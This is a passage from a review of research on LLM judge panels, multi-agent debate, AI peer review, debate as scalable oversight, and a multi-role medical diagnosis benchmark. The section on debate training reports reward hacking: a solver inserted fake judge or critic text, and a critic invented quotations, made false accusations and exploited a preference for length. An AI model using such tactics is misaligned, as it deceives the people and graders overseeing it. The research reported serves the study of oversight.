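The parallel version also beat one judge by about 14 points on each of two other test sets. These gains are much larger than ChatEval's original ones, but in Harrasse and colleagues' own breakdown, none of the 12.6-point gain came from the debate between advocates. A single juror without a persona scored 72.5%, the same as the single judge. Five jurors without personas scored 81.3%, and adding personas brought them to 85.1%. The extra jurors therefore accounted for 8.8 points of the gain and the personas for the other 3.8.

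If the lone juror had read the advocates' arguments, the arguments made no difference to its accuracy. If it hadn't, the breakdown doesn't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of adding jurors. The natural comparison would be five jurors who read only the question and the two answers.

Harrasse and colleagues report that personas help mainly with subjective tasks such as writing and role-play. Personas raised accuracy on these tasks from 75.2% to 80.9%, but only from 80.1% to 80.6% on coding, mathematics and factual questions. The claim is plausible, but these figures seem inconsistent with the overall accuracy of 85.1%, which should lie between 80.6% and 80.9% if the two groups make up the whole test.

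### Deciding when to stop

In the multi-round version of D3, a debate stops when the gap between the two sides' scores stabilizes or the exchange reaches its budget. Of 1,200 debates, 58% stopped by the second round. This stopping rule used 40% fewer tokens than five fixed rounds would have, and forcing debates to continue changed only 6% of verdicts.

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule for when to stop debating a whole batch of items. Several judges debate each item until they all agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. If they reach the maximum without agreeing, the majority decides.

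After each round of discussion, a program counts how many judges are right on each item and fits a curve to the distribution of these counts. The curve is a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions, so it can have one peak for items that most judges get right and another for items that most get wrong. The program compares the curves for successive rounds using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The discussion stops when this gap stays small.

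Suppose that two or fewer of five judges are correct on 30% of items after the first round, 22% after the second and 21% after the third. If the gap between successive rounds is largest at that point of the distribution, the statistic falls from 0.08 to 0.01, and another round is unlikely to be worth running. The rule detects that accuracy has stopped changing, whether it is high or low. Counting correct verdicts requires an answer key, so someone with unmarked essays would first have to choose the number of rounds using a marked sample.

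Hu, Tan and colleagues report that debate produced significantly more accurate verdicts than majority voting, on tasks with and without images, and that the stopping rule greatly reduced computation. They also prove that debate beats a vote on the judges' first answers. Under Choi and colleagues' theorem, discussion leaves the expected belief unchanged, but the two proofs start from different assumptions. Hu, Tan and colleagues assume that at least one judge begins with the right interpretation of the task, that the task fits that interpretation better than any other, and that judges who share an interpretation answer independently.

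They acknowledge that the independence assumption can fail if judges copy one another or share strong biases, and that assuming one true interpretation is less justified for ambiguous tasks. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to scoring essays, where two good teachers may reasonably disagree about what matters.

### A strict judge and a lenient one

The clearest test of discussion in this kind of scoring produced results unfavorable to the panel. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six models score 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on several criteria. The reference score was the average of two human ratings for each essay and three for each summary.

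Their panel consisted of a strict judge and a lenient judge, both played by the same model. The strict judge assumed that the text had flaws and gave high scores only for strengths it could point to. The lenient judge gave a score of at least 3 unless there was an obvious flaw. Each judge then had four chances to read the other's scores and reasons and revise its own. The final score was the average of the two judges' scores. The baseline was a single judge with neither role.

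Song and colleagues tested three variations on the panel to find out what caused any difference. One used only the strict judge, with no discussion. Another kept the discussion but made both judges neutral. The third kept the strict and lenient roles but removed all numbers from what the judges read, in case the judges were shifting their scores toward any number they saw.

The table gives averages over the six models. The error is the typical distance from the human score, with large misses weighted more heavily. The ranking figure is a correlation that equals 1 if the judge ranks the texts in the same order as people did.

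| Method | Essays: error | Ranking | Average score | Summaries: error | Ranking | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 3.49 | – | – | 4.29 |
| One judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.35 | 0.682 | 0.458 | 3.94 |
| Strict and lenient panel | 0.935 | 0.424 | 2.90 | 0.813 | 0.409 | 3.83 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 2.73 | 0.884 | 0.447 | 3.67 |
| Two neutral judges | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.25 | 0.687 | 0.447 | 3.96 |
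| Panel with scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 2.77 | 0.994 | 0.368 | 3.67 |

The single judge had a lower error and a better ranking than every panel, although it made one call to the model and the panels made ten. The panel's scores were also too low. Without discussion, the average of the strict and lenient judges' scores would have been about 0.33 below the human average on both tasks. After discussion, the panel's scores were 0.59 below it on essays and 0.45 below it on summaries, so the lenient judge must have changed its scores more than the strict one did.

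The prompts are a likely reason. The lenient judge had to lower any score it had given without evidence, while the strict judge could ignore any strength it couldn't verify in the text. It is easier to point to a flaw than to show that a text has none.

Hiding the scores left the two judges further from each other and from human judgments, so seeing the scores had helped them coordinate. Song and colleagues conclude that the strict role caused most of the damage and the discussion itself caused little.

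That explains the errors well but the rankings less well. A strict judge working alone ranked the texts almost as well as the neutral one, so a user could correct much of its error by adding a constant to every score. On essays, discussion between two neutral judges lowered the ranking correlation by 0.053, about two thirds of the drop for the strict and lenient panel. On summaries, the drop for the neutral judges was only 0.011. At least for the essays, discussion seems to have made the judges less able to tell better work from worse, even without any roles.

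A lenient judge working alone had an even lower error than the ordinary single judge, 0.582 on essays and 0.498 on summaries, but ranked the texts slightly less well. The ordinary judge had given lower scores than people did on both tasks, so scoring higher would reduce the error even if the judgments were no better.

Results also varied widely by model. Gemma3-27B's error on essays was nearly the same in the panel as on its own. GPT-4o-mini's ranking correlation on essays fell from 0.516 to 0.315. For Qwen3.5-27B, two neutral judges did better than one on both tasks. But when it played both a strict and a lenient judge, the average score it gave essays fell from 2.76 before the discussion to 2.32 after it, further below the human average of 3.49. The two judges agreed almost completely after one exchange.

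Song and colleagues tried four pairings in which different models played the strict and lenient judges, but none had a lower error than the best single judge. The error on essays was 0.746 with Gemma3-27B as the strict judge and Qwen3.5-9B as the lenient one, and 1.143 with the roles swapped.

The models were fairly small, and the panel is only one of many possible designs. The task also differs from ChatEval's first test and D3, where judges choose between two answers. A judge that scores both answers a point too low still picks the same winner, so pairwise comparison hides the bias that distorted the panel's scores here.

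### Which report the authors preferred

An essay's score can be just a number, but a review of a research paper has to find particular problems and explain them. *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havránek and Iršová, 2026) tests whether debate makes such reviews more useful. Havránek and Iršová built two multi-agent debate tools, mad-research and paper-workshop, and expected them to beat a single pass by a leading model.

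Havránek and Iršová's study covered 44 meta-analyses in economics, which combine the results of earlier studies. The papers' own authors each ranked three AI reports on their paper by how useful they were for improving it. They didn't know which system had written which report, and all the reports had the same template and length. Havránek and Iršová had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

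The authors preferred the single pass, ranking it on average 0.66 places higher than mad-research (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places higher than paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). This implies an average rank of about 1.6 for the single pass and a little over 2 for the debate tools, where 1 is best. Paper-workshop used roughly thirty times as many tokens as the single pass.

Giving all the reports the same length was fair to the reader but may have put the debate tools at a disadvantage. If a longer process finds more problems, a length limit forces it to leave some out. The result therefore concerns the quality of reports of a given length. The authors were also rating usefulness for papers they had already finished.

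Gemini ranked paper-workshop first. It was the only judge whose model family had written none of the reports, so it can't have been favouring its own family's writing. If Havránek and Iršová had used Gemini as the judge in place of the authors, they would have reached a different conclusion, that thirty times the tokens was worth the money.

Authors and AI judges also disagreed about human referee reports. Authors who remembered the report from their journal usually ranked it first and never last, while three AI judges in a separate exercise almost always ranked the human report last. The authors relied on memory, and they may have judged the report differently because it had led to publication.

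Other readers do prefer AI reviews. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with reviews that well-paid experts had written and that editors and authors had considered unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that former journal editors and an AI judge both preferred the AI reviews in most of the blind comparisons.

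King and Worthington cite two more comparisons, with opposite results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. But two editors rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal higher on five of seven criteria. Editors and authors may want different things from a review, so researchers who find AI reviews "better" need to state who was choosing. None of these results gives a reason to add a debate, since a single pass can produce a good AI review.

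### Eight reviewers with shared errors

A conference relies on several reviewers because each may notice something the others missed. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI reviewers also notice what others missed. They had eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025, and compared these reviews with what the human reviewers and chairs had written.

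Individually, the eight models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as closely as other people's did, and Kimi K3 performed best. Together, however, the models were worth only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's.

The formula for effective votes shows how this can happen. Suppose one AI rating and one human rating have errors of the same average size, but errors correlate at 0.3 among models and 0.1 among people. Averaging eight models is then as accurate as averaging about three people, and even an unlimited number of models would only match about four and a half people.

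The written reviews also overlapped. The eight models' combined lists of weaknesses left out 33% to 47% of those that human reviewers raised. Some omissions may be matters of taste, and the measure doesn't count problems that only the models noticed.

When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but agreed no better with people's, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). Conformity can produce this pattern, and it also affects copies of a model that debate factual questions. Wei and colleagues found that the shared errors persisted through the authors' replies, the discussion and the final decision.

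In the last stage, nine AI models each acted as the chair who decides whether to accept a paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of submissions after reading AI reviews, and on 5.8% after reading the human reviews. The difference suggests that the AI reviews themselves led the chairs away from the real decision. For one rejected paper, all nine recommended acceptance after reading the AI reviews, but most recommended rejection after reading the human reviews.

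Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using a more varied set of models, pointing out weaknesses that reviewers had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

Discussion among human reviewers has a similar weakness. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) describes an experiment in which grant reviewers agreed more with others on their panel after discussion, but different panels agreed less with each other. It also describes an experiment in which two panels assessed the same 65 medical grant proposals. Agreement between the panels was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, whether they discussed the proposals or averaged their members' scores.

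These results also limit what comparing AI panels with people can show. If two human panels often disagree about the same proposal, a conference's decision is a noisy measure of a paper's quality, and an AI panel that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong.

### What agreement leaves out

When AI judges agree, that is still some evidence that people would make the same judgment. In *ReviewMap* (2026), three leading models sorted 470 reviewer comments by the kind of evaluation they made. The models' label matched the most common human label 94.7% of the time when they were unanimous and 57.5% of the time when they were split. But they were unanimous on 430 comments, which included 23 of the panel's 40 errors, so checking only the split cases would have missed more than half of the errors.

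*DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found that leading AI judges of debate responses agreed strongly with one another, partly because some came from the same model family. Their consensus did not reliably match the official scores.

Bias towards models from the same company is probably not the main problem, though. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested whether judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google favoured reviews written by their own company's models, and found no such preference on average. The test can't detect a bias shared by judges from all three companies, such as a preference for a certain style of prose, because that bias would raise every system's score alike.

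AI reviewers seem to share some habits. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that the newest GPT and Claude models drew more than half of the weaknesses they listed from papers' appendices. The share in recent human reviews was 27.6% and had risen since these models appeared. People usually treat an appendix as supporting material, while these models seem to read the paper as one continuous text. Adding a second such model to a panel would repeat the imbalance.

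Authors can also exploit the preferences that AI judges share. The position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI reviewers of conference papers agreed too much with one another, and that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores. A higher score after rewording is weak evidence that the research is any better.

Even scores that match human decisions can be coarse. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models with people on 300 submissions to a 2026 conference. All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none reproduced the human reviewers' distinction between papers chosen for a poster and the smaller group chosen for a talk.

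Testing correctness requires a different method. One option is to judge each criticism separately. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study with 45 scientists, which assesses whether each point is correct, important and supported by enough evidence from the reviewer. Another option is to put known errors into papers and count how many the reviewers find.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether leading models and two commercial review tools could find them. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

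On this test, a varied panel was clearly better than its best member. The difference from Wei and colleagues' result comes partly from how each study combined the reviews. Averaging scores preserves the errors that panel members share, while pooling their lists of problems catches an error even if only one reviewer noticed it. Pooling also doesn't require reviewers to discuss or read one another's reviews.

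Pooling also combines the judges' false alarms, which Litvak did not count. It is also unclear whether real papers contain the same mixture of errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports worse results for AI reviewers, which missed verified errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been shown. Adding the figures to the text slightly raised the scores and made the reviewers catch fewer errors.

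## Two AI debaters before a judge who knows less

In most of the debates and panels so far, everyone could read the same material. In this setup, two copies of a model defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge who lacks some of their information or skill reads the exchange and picks an answer. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. Researchers study this arrangement as a way to supervise AI systems whose answers people can't check for themselves, a problem known as scalable oversight.

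### Lies and refutations

The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, each trying to win the judge's verdict. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie, and only experiments can settle whether that is true.

One of their illustrations, given here with made-up figures, is about counting prime numbers. An agent says there are 78,500 primes below one million, which is two too many. The judge can't count them all, but the agent must also say how many there are in each half of the range. Those two counts have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong. The opponent names a half with a wrong count, and the agent has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 steps the two sides disagree about a single number, and the judge checks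 whether it is prime.

A debate follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, and if one debater lies, the opponent steers the debate towards the lie. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play, a judge who can only do quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need a limited amount of memory but possibly an enormous number of steps. If the judge sees only one side's answer and evidence, the limit is NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. They present these results as an analogy, since neither people nor trained models play perfectly.

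The claim also depends on debaters being unable to fake the evidence they reveal. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. The judge must be able to settle the last small point and be willing to accept an answer that contradicts a prior belief. The honest side must be able to find the flaw, and the original theory gave it an unrealistic amount of computation to do so. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest side needs far fewer steps.

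A system isn't necessarily safe to use just because honesty wins debates. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) sets out four claims that a developer would have to defend: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate means being mostly honest, the system stays honest during use, and the setting can tolerate some errors.

Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment, using images of handwritten digits. Two agents saw an image, each claimed it was a different digit, and they took turns revealing pixels to a simple image classifier that acted as the judge. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. After a debate over six pixels, the honest agent won on 88.9% of the images, even though it lost an image if any of nine possible lies succeeded. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest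 agent won only 74.4% of the time.

### Hidden stories and verified quotes

Later experiments replaced the picture with a story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In an invented example, the judge must decide whether a pilot turned back because of a lack of fuel or a signal from the ground. The debater for fuel quotes a line saying that the gauge was near empty. The debater for the signal quotes the next line, which says that the gauge had been broken for years. A program confirms that both lines are in the story. The judge could not have worked out either fact by reasoning alone, and the second quote corrects the impression left by the first. A single adviser arguing for fuel would have given the judge only the first quote.

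In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran such debates with human debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, standing in for future AI systems. The debaters argued over hard questions about science fiction stories of roughly 6,300 tokens. The researchers compared debate with a baseline called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. They also tried GPT-4 as debater and adviser.

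*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions but only AI debaters. Each debate lasted three rounds, and the judge read at most 900 words in total under either method. To make the debaters more persuasive, a program drew 16 possible arguments for each turn and kept the one that another model rated most convincing.

| Judge and debaters | Judge alone | One adviser | Two debaters |
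|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people, Michael and colleagues | – | 74% | 84% |
| People judging GPT-4, Michael and colleagues | – | 80% | 78% |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo, Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judging GPT-4-Turbo, Khan and colleagues | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The people in the third row did nearly as well as readers of the full story, who score at least 89% on such questions. An AI judge with access to the story scored 92.5%, so relying on the debate made the AI judge in the bottom row much less accurate.

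Judges made more mistakes with a lone human adviser than with two human debaters, even though advisers quoted slightly more new text per round than pairs of debaters did and their sessions ran longer. This doesn't support the idea that debate helps by revealing more of the text. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the failures with a lone adviser, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. However, Michael and colleagues added the adviser sessions only in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the participants changed over that time, which may explain part of the ten-point gap.

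Debate brought no benefit with GPT-4 in the same experiment. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did and often repeated itself. As an adviser, it was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one.

The most encouraging result for Irving's claim comes from Khan and colleagues, who found that the judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because persuasion helped the side with the right answer more. With a lone adviser, however, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate. When human judges went wrong after a debate, it was usually because the honest debater had chosen weak quotes, which suggests that better debaters would help further.

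All of this relies on the program that verifies quotes. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

The single adviser is also a rather artificial comparison. An ordinary chatbot is right more often than a coin flip, so a user who asks one for help should do better than these judges did. The comparison favours debate even more when the judge is an AI. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Julian Michael warns that AI judges accept a lone adviser's claims too readily. This partly explains debate's 22-point lead over the single adviser, so the rise from 48% for the judge alone to 76% with debate is better evidence.

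### When the judge can read everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to other kinds of task. A later study from the University of Buenos Aires, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), summarizes its main findings. Debate did better than a single adviser. But when the debaters had no text that the judge couldn't see, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered without help. It could even lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

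A verified quote is useful to a judge who couldn't have written the story. If the question is a mathematics problem that everyone can read, the debaters can offer only arguments, which no program can verify. To assess them, the judge needs the same ability it lacked when it tried the problem. A judge strong enough to check every argument could often have found the answer alone, and a very weak one can't tell a good objection from a bad one. Debate is most likely to help a judge between these extremes, who can follow a correction but wouldn't have thought of it.

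More recent tests on code, logic and mathematics fit this account. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat a single adviser only when the judge was above a minimum level of ability. The successful pairs included Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash. Their paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), proposes that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

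It also shows that a weak baseline can exaggerate a benefit. When the researchers simplified the prompt for one judge, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, the lead over a single adviser shrank, because the judge had been doing unusually badly with the adviser under the original prompt. The remaining lead was 0.073 on a scale from 0 to 1, a modest but statistically clear benefit from having an independent critic.

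### The Buenos Aires study

Carro and colleagues compared people and models as judges of the same kind of debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each. In one debate, a debater said the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which hurt Concorde. The other, who had to argue that no reliable supersonic aircraft existed, replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

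The study covers 507 people who were recruited online and told not to look anything up. Each person saw one debate or questioned one adviser, and chose between the statements both before and afterwards. Some then joined a discussion, but the figures below are from before that.

| What people saw | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
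| Debate, with a discussion among people to follow | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, with a discussion with two models to follow | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The published headline result is a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, the only change in the table that was statistically significant by itself. It comes from 92 people whose initial accuracy happened to be well below chance. But the people in the next two rows had done exactly the same task up to that point. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching from the wrong statement to the right one and 25 switching the other way. So the benefit is probably nearer 10 percentage points than 16, but the combined data are stronger evidence that it exists than the headline result alone.

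A single adviser made people much more confident but no more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 among the 92 people who read a debate. This is a good reason to show people an opposing case, even when it changes few answers.

Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges. Some gave their own view. Others received an instruction that gave them a general belief about the topic, true for half of them and false for the rest, so that they began near 50%, as people did. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

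| AI judge | Own view, before → after | Planted belief, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5%* | – |

In December 2026 the Argentine newspaper Perfil, in *Cuando las máquinas con IA discuten entre si*, reported the results as a paradox and as evidence for keeping people involved in supervision. The table only partly supports that reading. The contrast is in how much the judges improved, and every large commercial model judging from its own view still ended far more accurate than the people. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse but was still right 79% of the time.

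Large models also had less room to improve. GPT-5.2 got 15% of its answers wrong before debate, and debate cut those errors by more than a third, compared with about a fifth for the 324 people. With planted beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gained 7 to 10 points, similar to the gain for people. Gemma fell below chance after reading debates on questions it had mostly answered correctly, which should worry anyone planning to use a small model as a judge.

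The planted beliefs are also hard to interpret. The judge's instructions were to answer from the assigned point of view, but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge may have kept its answer because the debate was unconvincing or because it was keeping to its role.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The human judges mostly didn't know these facts, and the larger models probably knew most of them. If that is right, the difference between the human and model judges may come from what they already knew rather than from whether they were people or machines. The 2025 study of COVID-19 claims mentioned earlier also suggests this, since its AI judges with personas were more accurate than its human judges.

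The questions were about short facts, and no expert in the fields had checked them. The debaters also had no verified quotes, so people had to decide which account sounded more plausible, and it is somewhat surprising that this worked at all.

Combining the votes of several human judges improved accuracy. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, close to the 62.8% expected from three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

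Among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with planted beliefs, voting did not significantly improve accuracy, and requiring them to agree lowered it from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion, however, raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges differed in both model and persona, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

### Debaters trained to win

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but the debaters in these comparisons were not trained to debate; researchers only prompted them or selected their best arguments. Training matters because it could teach a model to be right or merely to exploit the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model by having it debate itself about stories the judge could not see, and the AI judge became about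 4 percentage points more accurate.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test from Google DeepMind. One model learned two roles on competition-style mathematics problems. The solver wrote an answer, and the critic argued that it was wrong. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The judge never changed, and in the baseline it read only the solver's answer.

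Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a failure called reward hacking. For example, it added text written as if by the judge or the absent critic. Such text appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete.

With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before and the solver kept its accuracy. At its peak, the solver solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. This small gain over the baseline is less useful than the accuracy staying near its peak, because someone without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Debate needed more training steps to reach its peak, so the comparison doesn't use equal amounts of training.

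One version of the critic's prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but the critic received more reward for attacking them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. In early trials with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic won votes with spurious objections.

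They then weakened the judge by switching off its written reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply brought its accuracy close to the level reached with the stronger judge, although its replies were full of capital letters and accusations. Invented quotations would have been easier to catch in the story debates, where a program marked every genuine quote. The same kind of program could compare a critic's quotations with the solver's text, but it couldn't be used to check whether an objection to the mathematics was sound.

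## One model playing five doctors in a diagnosis test

A doctor with a new patient has to decide what to find out as well as choose a diagnosis, while a debate judge only chooses between answers that others supply. Every test the doctor orders also costs money. Microsoft built a benchmark for this kind of step-by-step diagnosis and a system to take it, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). An orchestrator is a program that writes a model's prompts and acts on its replies. In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays a panel of five doctors.

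Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. Their benchmark has 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published between 2017 and 2025. The journal picks difficult and instructive cases, so they are much harder than those a doctor sees on a typical day at a clinic.

### The panel

Each doctor has a distinct job:

- **Dr. Hypothesis** keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, with probabilities, and updates it after each finding.
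- **Dr. Test-Chooser** picks up to three tests that would best separate the leading diagnoses.
- **Dr. Challenger** is the devil's advocate, who points to contrary evidence and proposes tests that could rule out the favourite.
- **Dr. Stewardship** suggests cheaper tests that would be just as informative and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- **Dr. Checklist** silently checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

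After a discussion, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

Nori and colleagues write that one model role-plays all five doctors, though news coverage such as IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) describes several AI agents consulting one another. In the transcript the paper prints, the doctors' remarks appear together in a single message. This looks like the arrangement that separates the roles least, since Dr. Challenger's objections come from the same run of the model as the diagnosis they are meant to challenge.

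### The gatekeeper, the judge and the bill

Two other models help run the test. The gatekeeper, OpenAI's o4-mini, has the whole case file, including the final diagnosis. It gives the diagnostician a summary of a few sentences, then releases further findings only on request. Requests must be specific, so "blood work" is too vague but "CBC" (complete blood count) is acceptable. The gatekeeper doesn't interpret results or offer hints.

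Diagnosticians often ask for something that isn't in the case file. In early trials the gatekeeper replied "Not Available", which revealed that the original doctors had not pursued that line of inquiry. It now invents a realistic result that fits the rest of the case, without marking it as invented.

When the diagnostician commits to an answer, a judge model, OpenAI's o3, compares it with the published diagnosis and scores it from 1 to 5 using a rubric that physicians wrote. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. For example, an answer that names the right disease but omits a secondary detail scores 4, while one that gets the cause of the disease badly wrong scores 3 and fails.

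The cost covers physician visits and tests. Each visit costs $300, however many questions the diagnostician asks, and ends when the diagnostician orders a test. A program translates each test into standard American billing codes and looks up the price in a large US health system's 2023 list. A language model estimates the price of the few tests that don't match a code.

### The patient who drank hand sanitizer

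One case shows what the panel is supposed to do. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated by drinking hand sanitizer. Nori and colleagues summarise how o3 handled the case both with a simple prompt and as the panel.

With the simple prompt, o3 focused too narrowly on the possibility that an antibiotic was poisoning the patient. It ordered expensive tests, including a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a total cost of $3,431.

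The panel went through these steps:

1. In the first round, Dr. Hypothesis noted that the timing made exposure to a toxin inside the hospital worth considering.
2. Before ordering any tests, the panel asked whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitizer.
3. The patient admitted it.
4. The panel ordered a blood test for toxic alcohols, which found raised acetone.
5. It gave the right diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

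At least $300 of that was for the visit, so the tests cost no more than $495. The saving came from asking a good question rather than from getting the same tests at a lower price. Nori and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and we can't tell from one pair of runs how often o3 would have asked the same question with the simple prompt.

### A full transcript

The researchers print the whole exchange for another case, which the journal published on 26 June 2025. They ran the panel on it the same day, so the model could not have memorised the answer. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. Scans had found thickened tissue around her heart, major blood vessels and other organs.

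The panel began with three rounds of five questions each. It learned that the patient was very thirsty, passed a lot of urine and had thickened tissue around both her kidneys. It listed its leading diagnoses only after these rounds, ranking IgG4-related disease (an immune disorder) first, then Erdheim-Chester disease (a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in tissue), then lymphoma. It chose a cheap blood test for the antibody IgG4. Dr. Challenger said that bone involvement would point to Erdheim-Chester disease but agreed to do the blood test first, and Dr. Stewardship approved.

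The IgG4 level was normal, so Erdheim-Chester disease moved to the top of the list. The panel ordered a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a genetic test on the biopsy tissue. All three supported this diagnosis, and the panel gave it as its answer, which was correct. The orchestrator then asked whether the panel was sure and suggested considering other diagnoses and further tests. The panel repeated its answer.

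No doctor in this exchange overruled another. Dr. Challenger's main contribution was to mention the bones. This may have led to the X-rays a turn later, although Dr. Test-Chooser might have thought of them anyway. Dr. Stewardship approved both sets of tests unchanged.

The gatekeeper had also invented several of the results, including the normal IgG4 level, the biopsy and the X-rays. The X-rays showed the pattern the panel had just described as typical of Erdheim-Chester disease. A model that knows the diagnosis will tend to invent results that fit it well, while real patients' results often fit less well. This could make the benchmark easier than real diagnosis, for people as well as models.

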